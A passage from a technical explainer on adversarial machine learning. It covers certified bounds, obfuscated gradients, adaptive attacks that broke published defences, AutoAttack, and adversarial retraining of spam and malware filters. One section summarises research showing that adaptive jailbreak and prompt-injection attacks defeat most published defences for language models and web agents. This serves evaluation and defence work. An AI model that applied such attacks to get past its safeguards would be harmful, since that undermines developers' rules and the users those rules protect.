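Certifying larger changes takes many more copies. With σ = 0.25 and 200 copies that all receive the same label, the learner can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.966, which certifies changes up to 0.46. With 10,000 unanimous copies, it can certify changes up to 0.80, which is less than double the distance for fifty times the computation. More noise also helps, but it makes the copies harder to classify. In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026), doubling σ to 0.50 raised the certified accuracy for changes of size 2 from 5.4% to 24.8% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

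### How far apart the bounds are

The gap between the error an attack finds and the error a verifier cannot rule out depends mainly on how the learner trained the network. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained one kind of network on altered pictures and another kind partly on interval bounds, so that a verifier could handle it. They attacked both with AutoAttack and tried to certify both with the verifier that won the 2026 competition. The table shows their accuracies converted to errors. TinyImageNet, like CIFAR-10, is a collection of small pictures.

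| Network and data | Largest change per pixel | Clean error | Error under attack | Certified upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for certification, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 20.8% | 31.6% | 34.9% |
| Trained for certification, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 46.3% | 63.3% | 64.2% |
| Trained for certification, TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 59.9% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Trained on altered pictures, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 11.3% | 27.6% | about 100% |
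| Trained on altered pictures, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 26.5% | 58.0% | about 100% |

The bounds for the networks trained for certification are at most 3.3 percentage points apart. At 8/255, the worst-case error is known to within a percentage point, but it is over 63%, and the network misclassifies almost half of the unaltered pictures. The other network misclassifies far fewer unaltered pictures and somewhat fewer attacked ones, but its worst-case error could be anywhere from 58% to nearly 100%.

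That upper figure reflects the verifier's limits more than the network's. Melis and colleagues tried only the first ten pictures for each such network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and the verifier certified none. At that rate, 10,000 pictures could take almost four months. If the ten were a random sample, zero successes would still be compatible with a certified share of about 26% across all the pictures. A picture that the verifier couldn't certify in time may also be safe.

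Smoothing can also leave a wide gap. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a difference of up to 30 points between the share of correctly classified inputs that stayed correct under attack and the certified accuracy. According to the paper, this difference is only a rough guide because the two figures use different norms to measure changes and have different denominators. The attack was also built on a different model and then transferred. An attack aimed at the smoothed classifier might have left fewer inputs correctly classified, which would have narrowed the gap.

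The highest accuracy under attack and the highest certified accuracy come from different networks. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists a CIFAR-10 classifier that keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack with changes of up to 8/255. The highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list for the same limit is 40.39%, from a network with a specialised design. The first figure is much better, but it gives only a lower bound of 24.72% on that classifier's worst-case error. The evidence that the error isn't much higher is that AutoAttack's attacks didn't cause more mistakes.

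## Checking that the simulated adversary is strong enough

Suppose an evaluator tests the toy filter with an adversary that has a budget of 1 and only ever tries adding "report". This gets the spam that contains only "winner" through, and the spam with "free" and "meeting" passes unaltered. The spam that contains only "free" still scores 1 with "report" added, so the filter catches it. With the one false alarm, the measured error is 3/10. Adding "meeting" would have got the "free" spam through, so the true error is 4/10, and the adversary's poor search has made the filter look stronger than it is.

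As long as an attack keeps to the rules, a weakness in it can only make the classifier look better. Testers can easily miss such a weakness, because they have often designed the defence themselves and have little reason to keep looking once the attacks fail. Carlini and colleagues advise designers to try as hard as they can to break their own defence at that point. They note that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable error in how people apply them.

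### Gradients that mislead an attack

Projected gradient descent uses the gradient to determine which way to change each pixel. A defence can make the gradient useless for this without removing any of the misclassified pictures. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways this happens: gradients can vanish, shatter or become random.

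A vanishing gradient is too small to use. Suppose a classifier gives three classes scores of 10, 6 and 2, and the first class is correct. To get probabilities, classifiers usually raise e to the power of each score and divide by the total, which gives 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%. An attack can follow the gradient to lower the 98.2%. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change any picture's label, but it brings the probabilities so close to 1, 0 and 0 that a computer working at ordinary precision rounds them to exactly those values. The gradient is then zero for every pixel, so it gives the attack no direction to move in.

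Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that almost every entry of a published CIFAR-10 classifier's gradient was zero. When they divided the classifier's scores by a constant, which changes no label, a gradient-based attack measured its robustness much more accurately than before. Gradients can also vanish, or grow out of control, when a defence passes its input through a network many times in a row.

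A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains a step with no useful slope. One example is thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, brightnesses of 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000, so the slope is zero, even though an increase to 0.71 would change the row and perhaps the label.

If a defence is randomised, its gradient changes from one run to the next, so a step that helps the adversary against one random draw may not help against another.

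Athalye and colleagues have a remedy for each problem. For shattered gradients, the attack runs the picture through the real defence, but computes the gradient as if the step that breaks it were a smooth function that does nearly the same thing. If that step only cleans up the picture slightly, the attack can treat it as leaving the picture unchanged. For random gradients, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws before each change to the picture. For vanishing gradients, it searches over a different set of variables, chosen so that the computation that makes the gradient vanish drops out. These gradients are only approximate, but the evaluator still runs the finished picture through the real defence.

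Designers still build defences that mislead the attacker's search, sometimes on purpose. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) protects a classifier that attackers can query but not inspect. The method adjusts the probabilities the classifier returns so that a gradient estimated from them points in an unhelpful direction. The top label never changes, so the classifier makes the same mistakes on the same inputs and its worst-case error doesn't change. The method can raise the number of queries an attacker needs, but only if the attacker uses the probabilities instead of the labels.

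If a classifier withstands an attack because the attacker's queries are limited, whether it counts as robust depends on whether real attackers face that limit, as a spammer who pays for every test email does. A limit on the attacker's computing time is harder to justify. Athalye and colleagues argue that one defence is no more robust than another just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

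### What makes an attack adaptive

An adaptive attack is one designed after the defence is complete, using full knowledge of how the defence works and staying within the agreed rules. If the learner changes the defence in response, the attacker has to adapt again. Athalye and colleagues compare a final adaptive attack to test data, because both should be used only after the design is fixed. By this definition, Dalvi and colleagues never ran an adaptive attack on their adversary-aware filter.

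Even the best well-known attack isn't enough to test a new defence, because the attack's designers tuned it to earlier classifiers. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a detector that added random noise to each picture and measured how the class scores changed. The detector's designers expected altered pictures to react to noise differently from ordinary ones, and reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks.

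The theory behind the detector was true of the attacks its designers had tried. Some attacks stop as soon as the label changes, which leaves the picture so close to the decision boundary that noise easily changes the label back. Others push the wrong class's score as high as possible, which makes the classifier's confidence abnormal. An attacker doesn't have to do either. Tramèr and colleagues altered each target picture until its scores matched those of an ordinary picture from another class, and kept matching when noise was added. The classifier got every altered picture wrong, and the detector flagged none of them, though it did flag some ordinary pictures by mistake.

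A gradient attack can also be weak because it maximises the wrong loss. If a high loss doesn't mean that the attack has succeeded, even a perfect search can fail. One defence in the same study used a separate detector for each class and accepted the classifier's label only if that class's detector confirmed it. To get a picture of a cat accepted as a dog, an attacker has to fool both the classifier and the dog detector. The designers' own attack fooled the classifier and then raised the score of whichever wrong-class detector was highest, which might be the truck detector even if the classifier's label was dog. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong class at a time, raised the score of only that class's detector, and kept the best result. This reduced accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%.

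### Retesting published defences

Athalye and colleagues retested all nine defences accepted at the machine learning conference ICLR 2018 that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access but offered no proof of it. Seven relied on misleading gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the limits that the designers had chosen. The table shows some of the results as accuracy under attack, which is 100% minus the transformed error.

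| Defence | Pictures | First reported | On retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding, trained on altered pictures | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Moving each picture towards more typical ones | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Transforming the picture first, strongest version | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |

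The designers of the resizing defence had considered an attack that covers many random draws but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues instead averaged over a sample of draws at each step of their attack. This reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the altered picture fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

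The attack that partly succeeded left the classifier with 55% accuracy on handwritten digits. The two defences that didn't rely on misleading gradients both trained their classifiers on altered pictures. Athalye and colleagues couldn't push the accuracy of either below what its designers had claimed. One kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel could change by at most 0.031, and the other kept 15% at about half that limit.

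By 2020 designers had taken the advice about adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defences had faced one in 2017, a third had in 2018, and nearly all had by the time of their own study. They chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and got around all thirteen. They had picked the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, before they knew how the tests would turn out, so the result isn't a failure rate for the whole field, but nor did they keep only the defences that fell. They used no new techniques. Some results, all on CIFAR-10:

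| Defence | First reported | On retest |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function designed to destroy gradients | 13.1% | 0% |
| Same, trained on altered pictures | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Several networks combined by an error-correcting code | 57% | under 5% |
| Several networks trained to disagree | 48.4% | 0% |
| Blending the input with other pictures | about 57% | 43.9% |
| One detector per class, used as the classifier | 55% | 37% |

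The adversary could change each pixel by at most about 0.031, or 0.01 for the networks trained to disagree. The blending defence kept 43.9% accuracy, but the same classifier kept 42.5% without blending, so blending added almost nothing. The activation function lowered accuracy, since an ordinary network of the same type keeps over 40% when trained on altered pictures.

Simple changes to the attack removed most of the measured accuracy of the networks trained to disagree. The original evaluation had used ten steps of projected gradient descent. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Using 50 steps cut it to 20%, and 250 steps to 10%, after which more steps made no difference. Making three attempts per picture brought it to 7%. Because the remaining pictures resisted this attack, the researchers switched to one that starts from a badly distorted picture the classifier gets wrong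 and moves back towards the original for as long as the label stays wrong. This lowered accuracy to 5%, and repeating it a few times lowered it to zero.

The idea behind a defence can have some value even if the defence fails a retest. One of the thirteen defences dropped pixels at random and reconstructed the picture before classifying it. The best attack on the version that hadn't been trained on attacks left 15% accuracy. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the reconstruction and attacked only the network behind it, they couldn't reduce its accuracy below 10%, which is remarkable for a network without such training. Training on damaged pictures seems to have made it slightly robust.

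### AutoAttack and automated testing

Croce and Hein wanted a test that an evaluator could run without tuning anything. The step size in projected gradient descent is one setting that people get wrong, so their version adjusts it automatically. It begins with a step of twice the permitted change. At fixed checkpoints, if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, it halves the step and returns to the picture with the highest loss so far. It also halves the step if the highest loss has stopped rising.

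They also replaced the usual loss with one that ignores the scale of the scores. If z₁ ≥ z₂ ≥ z₃ are the three highest scores and z_y is the score of the correct class, the new loss is

−(z_y − highest score of any other class) / (z₁ − z₃)

With scores of 10, 6 and 2 and the first class correct, the loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. It is still −0.5 with scores of 1,000, 600 and 200, so multiplying the scores by 100 no longer hides the gradient. The loss is positive only when a wrong class has the highest score.

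With its best ordinary setting, projected gradient descent reduced the average accuracy of 43 classifiers to 54.84% using the usual loss and 50.47% using the new one. Choosing the step size automatically lowered these accuracies to 54.00% and 48.53%. Changing the loss therefore lowered average accuracy more than changing the step size did.

AutoAttack combines projected gradient descent under both losses with two other attacks. One looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The other uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries, trying random changes to square patches of the picture. Croce and Hein ran the package on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Measured accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and in all but one with a version that used slightly more computation. For 13 classifiers the accuracy fell by more than 10%. Most of the overestimates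 were much smaller than those in the two studies of selected defences.

*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) calls AutoAttack the "community-standard" combination of attacks, and many papers report its result as the robust accuracy. Croce and Hein offered it as a minimum test that every new defence should face before its designers try more specific tests.

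There is good evidence that the minimum isn't enough. Tramèr and colleagues had argued that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences they studied. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that takes reusable parts from existing hand-made attacks and searches for a combination suited to each defence. On 10 of the 24 defences tested, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more successful alterations than AutoAttack, and on the other 14 it did about as well or better. These results show that a program can do part of the adapting, but not how much a person who had studied each defence would have added. A program that recombines known parts is also unlikely to find a weakness that needs a new part.

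### The same mistake with language models

Researchers who defend language models have mostly gone back to testing against fixed lists of known attacks. Their defences address jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a model break its developer's rules, and prompt injections, in which somebody hides instructions in material that the model will read. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

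Four of the twelve were detectors, which are classifiers in the sense of the learner-adversary game because they read a text and either flag it as malicious or let it through. Adaptive attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. Many of the successful texts looked harmless, so a detector strict enough to stop them would, like an overly strict spam filter, also flag a good deal of legitimate material.

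Nasr and colleagues consider evaluation in this area worse than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier, partly because search works less well on text. Automated attacks on image classifiers are reliable and take little compute, while those on language models are slow and need a lot of tuning, and people who attack by hand still often do better. Scoring is also harder. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the classifier mislabels the altered picture, but evaluators often use a second language model to decide whether an attack on a language model worked. The second model can also be fooled, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successes by hand.

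In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) test defences for agents that operate websites on a user's behalf. Their attacker knows how the defence works but can't see its internal weights, and gets at most ten rounds of feedback. Even with these limits, the attacks succeeded 91.87% of the time on average across 10 set-ups for agents that see only the screen, and 91.99% across 11 set-ups for agents that can also read the page's code.

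One kind of defence has so far held up better. It puts fixed rules around the model to limit what it can do, whatever it has read, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out that the evidence for these defences still comes mainly from fixed attacks. They tested one such defence on a small open model. It cut the success rate of the fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to the defence succeeded 2.6% of the time.

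The last figure is less reassuring than it looks. An attacker who knows the defence can always use the fixed attacks, so the best adaptive attack must succeed at least 4.2% of the time. Either Narisetty and colleagues did not write the best adaptive attack, or its lower success rate was due to chance. They describe the test as a single small data point and leave stronger, optimised attacks for later work.

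### Checks that an evaluator can run

An attacker with more options should never do worse. Most of the standard checks apply this principle, and a result that violates it means the attack is at fault. Carlini et al. and Athalye et al. recommend these checks, among others.

| Check | What failure looks like | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the budget step by step | The error falls at a larger budget | The search gets lost in the larger space |
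| Remove the budget | The error stops short of total failure | A bug, or misleading gradients |
| Add query-only and random attacks | They succeed where the full-knowledge attack fails | Misleading gradients |
| Compare one large step with many small ones | The single step causes more errors | The longer search gets stuck |
| Double the steps, add restarts | The error keeps rising | The search stopped too soon |
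| Switch the defence off | The attack still fails | The attack doesn't work on anything |
| Compare with an attack that ignores the defence | The adaptive attack does no better | The attack isn't really adapted |

Several of the defences above failed one of these checks in their designers' own results. The networks combined by an error-correcting code reportedly kept nearly 40% accuracy when each pixel could change by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a change of that size can turn any picture into the same plain grey. The classifier can give the grey picture only one label, and with ten equally common classes that label is right for a tenth of the pictures. No classifier can exceed 10% accuracy at this limit, so the attack must have failed on many pictures where a successful change existed. The designers had taken the same results as evidence that their gradients were sound, because accuracy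 fell quickly at first as the allowed change grew.

Thermometer encoding failed the query-only check. Its designers reported 80% accuracy against an attack with full knowledge of the classifier, but 67% against pictures altered to fool a different classifier. An attacker with full knowledge could have used those pictures too. The blending defence failed the last check in the table because the attack meant to be adaptive did hardly any better than one that ignored the blending.

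The query-only check is less useful against random defences, because existing query-only attacks handle randomness poorly and can fail for that reason alone. Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the random draw first. If the attack still fails, randomness isn't the cause, and the evaluator should look for a bug. Once the attack succeeds, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness and see whether the success rate declines.

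The number of steps needed depends on the classifier and the attack. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at a limit of 8/255, Carlini and colleagues expect full-knowledge attacks to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, while query-only attacks may need more than 100,000 queries. They recommend at least one run with about ten random starting points. They also recommend comparing attacks picture by picture, because two attacks with the same average success rate may succeed on different pictures. If a query-only attack succeeds on pictures that a gradient attack missed, something is wrong with the gradient attack, even if each fools the classifier on 40% of the pictures.

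### When the rules restrict the changes

The checks come from image research, where an attacker with a large enough budget can turn any picture into any other, but the adversary in the ten-email example may only add words. The table applies four of the checks to two adversaries, one who adds only "report" and one who tries every permitted addition, with the budget starting at 1.

| Check | Adds only "report" | Tries every addition |
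|---|---|---|
| Raise the budget to 2 | 3/10 again: passes | 4/10 again: passes |
| Repeat the search | 3/10 again: passes | 4/10 again: passes |
| Remove the budget | 3/10: fails | 4/10: fails |
| Compare with random additions | random additions reach 4/10: fails | 4/10 for both: passes |

Removing the budget makes even a perfect adversary look weak, because adding words never gets the spam with "free" and "winner" past the classifier. Total failure here also means an error of 5/10 rather than 10/10, since the classifier would miss all four spams and raise one false alarm.

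An evaluator can fix the check by removing the rules as well as the budget. If the adversary may also delete words, it can remove "free" and "winner", and a working search should reach 5/10. A search that stays at 3/10 has a fault. This tests the search program but not the filter, because a real spammer wouldn't delete the sales pitch. The same applies to malware. A search that must keep the program working may stop short of total failure because the detector is good or because the search is bad, and an evaluator who removes only the budget can't tell which.

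Two other checks suit restricted rules. One is to plant a weakness and see whether the attack finds it, much as Carlini and colleagues advise trying new attacks on deliberately broken classifiers. An evaluator could make the toy filter pass any email that contains "agenda". A search through all the words would find this weakness, but an adversary who only adds "report" never would. The other check is to shrink the problem until an exhaustive search is possible. Ten candidate words give only 1,024 combinations of additions, so the evaluator can compute the true error and compare it with the error the attack found. An attack that fails on ten words needs fixing before anyone trusts its result, though one that does well on ten may still do badly on 1,000.

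Gradually raising the budget remains a valid check under any rules, as long as each larger budget allows everything the smaller one did. A flat curve isn't a failure in itself, as both columns show.

### What a list of failed attacks can establish

Carlini and colleagues warn that their list of checks is "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect some useless defences to pass every check, and they know of strong ones that don't. The detector that watched for reactions to noise seems, from what its paper reported, to be a useless defence that would pass. Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning signs in its published results, partly because there were so few results, and then reduced its detection rate to zero. A check can mislead even when an evaluator runs it properly, as happened with the networks trained to disagree. The attack on them had settled after 250 steps, and doubling the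 steps changed nothing. The measured accuracy was 10%, but the true figure was 0%.

Even with better checks, nobody can test a classifier against attacks that nobody has thought of. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A certified bound avoids this problem when someone can compute a useful one.

Failed attacks can't prove that no better attack exists, but they do help evaluators judge how likely one is, depending on who ran them. When outsiders retested defences that designers had tested themselves, they found much higher errors for seven of nine in 2018, all thirteen in 2020 and most of twelve in 2025. A designer's own figure for a new defence therefore deserves little weight, however many attacks the designer tried. Training on altered pictures, by contrast, survived the 2018 retest, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial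 Examples* (2026) still counts it among the defences that withstand adaptive evaluation, although it takes a lot of computation and lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. People who would have gained from breaking it have failed for eight years, which is much better evidence than a low error reported in the paper that introduced a defence.

Few defences are retested. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues estimated that for every ten papers proposing defences, only one paper set out to retest earlier ones. Designers can make a retest more likely by publishing their code and the trained classifier. When Athalye and his co-authors had to rebuild defences themselves, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing them.

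Whether an attack is strong enough also depends on the defence. Tramèr and colleagues had to decide when to stop attacking the defence with one detector per class, whose better version still had 37% accuracy under their attack. They thought a much stronger attack was unlikely because the defence was simple and they saw no reason to suspect misleading gradients. They also thought their attack was simple enough to leave little room for mistakes. Doubling the steps to 200 and using ten restarts lowered the accuracy by only one more percentage point. They still described their evaluation as empirical, and the 63% error they measured remains a lower bound on the worst-case error.

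## Training a classifier that expects the attack

So far the learner has trained on old mail, and only the evaluator has considered how spammers might respond to the finished filter. A learner who expects spammers to add innocent words can prepare for this during training. The simplest way is to flag more mail. Changing the constant in the toy filter's score from −1 to +1 raises every score by 2, so spammers have to add more innocent words to get through. The table gives the error of the original and adjusted filters when the adversary may only add words.

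| Filter | No adversary | Budget 1 | Budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant −1 | 2/10 | 4/10 | 4/10 |
| Constant +1 | 3/10 | 3/10 | 4/10 |

On unaltered mail, the stricter filter catches all four spams but flags three legitimate emails: the one with "free", the one with "winner" and "meeting", and the one with no listed words. With a budget of 1, no spam gets past it. With a budget of 2, the spammer whose message contains only "winner" can add "meeting" and "report", which lowers the score to exactly 0.

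Which filter is better therefore depends on the adversary's budget. The original filter makes fewer errors when there is no adversary, the stricter one makes fewer at a budget of 1, and they tie at a budget of 2. In the tie, the original filter misses three spams and raises one false alarm, while the stricter one misses one spam and raises three false alarms. If a false alarm counts as much as ten missed spams, the original filter's weighted total is 13 and the stricter one's is 31.

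Which filter is better also depends on how many spammers adapt. Suppose each adapts with probability q. At a budget of 1, the original filter makes 2 + 2q mistakes on average and the stricter one always makes 3, so the stricter filter is better only if q is above 1/2. At a budget of 2, the averages are 2 + 2q and 3 + q, so the stricter filter is never better.

Raising the constant is a crude defence, because the filter still gives spammers credit for the same innocent words. Consider a filter with different weights that flags any email with a score above 0:

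score = 3·free + winner − meeting

This filter makes one mistake on the unaltered emails and two when the spammer has a budget of 1 or 2. No filter built on these four words can do better, because one legitimate email contains the same listed words as a spam, and the "winner" spam also matches a legitimate email once the spammer adds "meeting". So a learner who can adjust all the weights may avoid the trade-off between clean and transformed error, at least on data this simple. With ten emails, the filter can be found by hand, but with thousands of emails and words, the learner needs a systematic method to find one.

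### A problem with two levels

The learner wants the classifier that does best after the adversary has replied to it. Written as a formula, the task is to choose the parameters w that minimise

Σ ℓ(f(x), −1) over benign x + Σ ℓ(f(x\*), +1) over malicious x + δ‖w‖

Here f is the score that the classifier with parameters w gives an input, ℓ is the learner's loss, and x\* is the best response to that classifier by an adversary whose ideal instance is x. The last term penalises complexity. Ordinary training solves the same problem with x in place of x\*.

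That substitution makes the problem much harder because the adversary's reply depends on w, so the learner has to solve one optimisation problem inside another. When the learner lowers the weight of one word, spammers may switch to another, and the loss can jump. To evaluate each candidate w, the learner has to compute an attack on every malicious training instance. Brückner and Scheffer point out that two-level problems are NP-hard even when every objective and constraint is linear.

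### A formula for the reply

Brückner and Scheffer made the problem manageable by choosing a cost for which a formula gives the sender's reply. Their sender changes an email from x to x′ so as to minimise

ℓₛ(w·x′) + (ρ/2)·‖x′ − x‖²

where w·x′ is the filter's score, ℓₛ is the sender's loss from that score, and ρ is the sender's resistance to change. Setting the derivative to zero gives

x′ = x − (ℓₛ′/ρ)·w

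where ℓₛ′ is the slope of the sender's loss at the new score. The sender moves every email in the direction opposite to w, and the only unknown is how far. The score falls by ℓₛ′‖w‖²/ρ. The learner can put this into its own loss and solve a single-level problem with one extra unknown and one extra equation per email.

In the simplest version, the sender's loss is the score itself, so its slope is 1. The toy filter's squared weights sum to 9 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 18, so with ρ = 9 every score falls by 2. A learner who expects this drop requires a wider margin for spam than for legitimate mail. This is much like raising the constant. Brückner and Scheffer show that, with the hinge loss, this version is equivalent to an existing method, the support vector machine with uneven margins.

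To lower the score by 2 in the same example, the sender reduces "free" by 1/3 and "winner" by 2/9, and raises "meeting" by 2/9 and "report" by 1/9. A real email can't contain a third less of a word, but the theorem requires a feature space in which every such value is possible. The theorem also requires the sender's loss to be smooth and convex (curving upwards everywhere), which rules out an adversary who simply maximises the learner's loss. The resulting optimisation problem is generally not convex, so a solver may stop at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall.

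This adversary represents all senders, so legitimate mail can change as well as spam. In a version with a logistic loss, which flattens out at low scores, legitimate mail rarely changes. At the lowest resistance tested, senders added or deleted about 32 words per spam email and 3 per legitimate one.

In Brückner and Scheffer's tests on later real mail, the logistic version did significantly better than a support vector machine in 69 comparisons and significantly worse in 6. It did significantly better than logistic regression in 57 and significantly worse in 5. They trained each filter on only 400 emails, and the advantage shrank as they used more. The methods hardly differed on a collection that covered a few months of 2007, and Brückner and Scheffer attribute this to the mail having changed so little. The method seems to help when mail has drifted since training, but nobody was attacking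 the filters in these tests.

Later methods don't need a formula for the adversary's best response. *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2019) simulates an adversary who takes a fixed number of small steps towards that response, then calculates how changing the learner's parameters would change where the adversary ends up. One version of the calculation stores every step and stays fast as the number of parameters grows, while the other saves memory by storing only the current step but slows down as parameters are added. Both assume that the learner knows what the adversary wants, that there is a single best response, and that features can change gradually.

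### Writing out every attack

Li and Vorobeychik treat each word as either present or absent. They turn the two-level problem into a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each malicious email and each possible altered version, a variable is 1 if the adversary sends that version and 0 if it doesn't. Constraints make each adversary choose exactly one version, with the lowest cost of any that pass the filter. If that cost exceeds the adversary's budget, the program uses the original email instead.

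The solution is exact for a linear classifier, but the full program is far too large to solve. With 30 words there are over a billion possible emails, and the program has constraints for each one. Li and Vorobeychik shrink it in two ways. They group the malicious instances into 100 clusters and use the average of each cluster in place of its members. They also start with a short list of attacks and solve the program for those alone. They then add the best attack on the resulting filter to the list and solve again, repeating until the list stops growing.

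These shortcuts make the method less exact. A cluster's average may not resemble any particular spammer, and Li and Vorobeychik's search for new attacks, which is based on Lowd and Meek's, can miss the lowest-cost one. Even so, in their simulations the method significantly outperformed a standard support vector machine and two versions of Brückner and Scheffer's filter. The test favoured the method, though, because the simulated adversary had a cost budget, as the method assumes.

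The penalty on the weights also pushes many of them to zero, so the program accounts for the adversary when it selects words, unlike a learner who removes words to fit old mail. But the program can handle only a few dozen words, far fewer than a real spam filter uses.

### Retraining until the attacks repeat

Li and colleagues proposed RAD ("retraining with adversarial examples"), a method that works with any learning algorithm and any simulated attack.

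1. Train a classifier on the original data.
2. Compute the adversary's reply to it for every malicious training instance.
3. Add each new reply to the training data, labelled malicious, and keep everything already there.
4. Retrain, and repeat from step 2 until no new replies appear.

The ten emails are enough for a short example in which the adversary may add one word and the learner minimises the number of mistakes. The original toy filter lets through two altered spams, "free, meeting" and "winner, report". The learner adds both to the data, making twelve emails. Suppose retraining produces the filter 3·free + winner − meeting, which makes one mistake on the twelve, the fewest possible. The "winner" spammer can still get through by adding "meeting", so the learner adds that message too.

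The combination "winner, meeting" now appears once as spam and once as legitimate mail, so every filter makes at least two mistakes on the thirteen emails. The current filter makes exactly two, so the learner keeps it. The adversary's next replies are all already in the data, so the process stops.

Two is also the number of mistakes this filter makes on the original ten emails under attack. In general, the final training loss can't be lower than the loss under attack. Call the final training loss R, and let A(w) be the loss that the two-level problem assigns to parameters w. When the process stops, the adversary's reply to the final classifier is already in the training data for every malicious instance, so R includes the loss on all those replies. R also includes the original malicious instances and the replies to earlier classifiers, and these can only add to it, because a loss is never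 negative. Therefore

lowest possible A ≤ A(final w) ≤ R

This bound concerns the loss on the training data, so it doesn't guarantee anything about new emails. It also covers only the attack that the learner used, and real spammers may find better ones. If the learner deletes old attacks, or gives them less weight to restore the balance between spam and legitimate mail, the proof fails. The bound can also be loose, since after ten rounds R may count ten outdated versions of each spam.

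Li and colleagues extend the result to a search that sometimes misses the best attack. Suppose there are 1,000 malicious training instances and the search fails on 1% of them. With 95% confidence, the lowest possible number of mistakes under attack (plus the complexity penalty) exceeds R by at most about 19. The learner needs an estimate of the failure rate to use this bound.

When the features can take only finitely many values, the process always ends, though in theory it could run through every possible email first. In practice, Li and colleagues needed between 5 and 20 rounds. On company email, with 30 words as features, the results were nearly as good as the mixed-integer program's and took far less time to compute. Li and colleagues also retrained filters that used 2,000 words as features.

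Retraining once is not enough. Tong and colleagues needed ten rounds to retrain the PDF detector SL2013 on attacks by EvadeML, and EvadeML showed clear signs of failing only after the sixth.

Li and colleagues found that retraining never made a classifier significantly worse on unaltered data and sometimes made it better. Tong and colleagues, however, found that retraining on altered feature vectors lowered the score of the numerical version of PDFRate from over 99.9% to slightly below 99%. The score measures how well a detector ranks malicious files above harmless ones, with 100% for a perfect ranking. Most of the drop occurred at very low false positive rates, where a real malware detector has to operate.

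### Expecting the wrong adversary

Every method so far trains the classifier against an assumed adversary. Li and colleagues tested the effect of assuming the wrong penalty for changes. They trained spam filters against an adversary whose penalty rises exponentially with the size of the change, then attacked them with one whose penalty rises quadratically. The retrained filters still performed well. In a later article, Li and Vorobeychik report considerable robustness to several errors of this kind.

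Li and colleagues also retrained a filter against a statistical model of how volunteers in an earlier experiment had tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past a filter. The retrained filter caught more of the volunteers' actual emails than an ordinary filter did. The volunteers were also much less successful than the computed attacks, which suggests that simulated adversaries may overstate the danger from people working by hand. But the volunteers had written their emails to evade the original filter and never had a chance to probe the retrained one.

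Mistakes about which changes an adversary can make do much more damage. Other attacks besides MalGAN got past the detectors Tong and colleagues had retrained on EvadeML's files. The numerical version of PDFRate retrained this way withstood only 30% of the attacks that rewrite names as numerical codes, and an attack that imitates harmless PDFs got past it most of the time. The version retrained on altered feature vectors instead withstood all the name-rewriting attacks and remained robust to the imitations.

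The difference makes sense because a learner who leaves out a kind of change doesn't train the classifier to withstand it. If the learner only misjudges how hard a change is for the adversary to make, the classifier still trains against the right kinds of change, though perhaps too few or too many of them.

A learner can also simulate the right kinds of changes but search poorly among them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (2025) examines PAD-SMA, a hardened Android malware detector. PAD-SMA had kept its accuracy above 83.45% against 15 gradient-based attacks that could make changes of any size. A new attack designed for yes-or-no features succeeded 36.34% of the time while changing fewer than ten features, and 94.56% with no limit.

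### Adversarial training of neural networks

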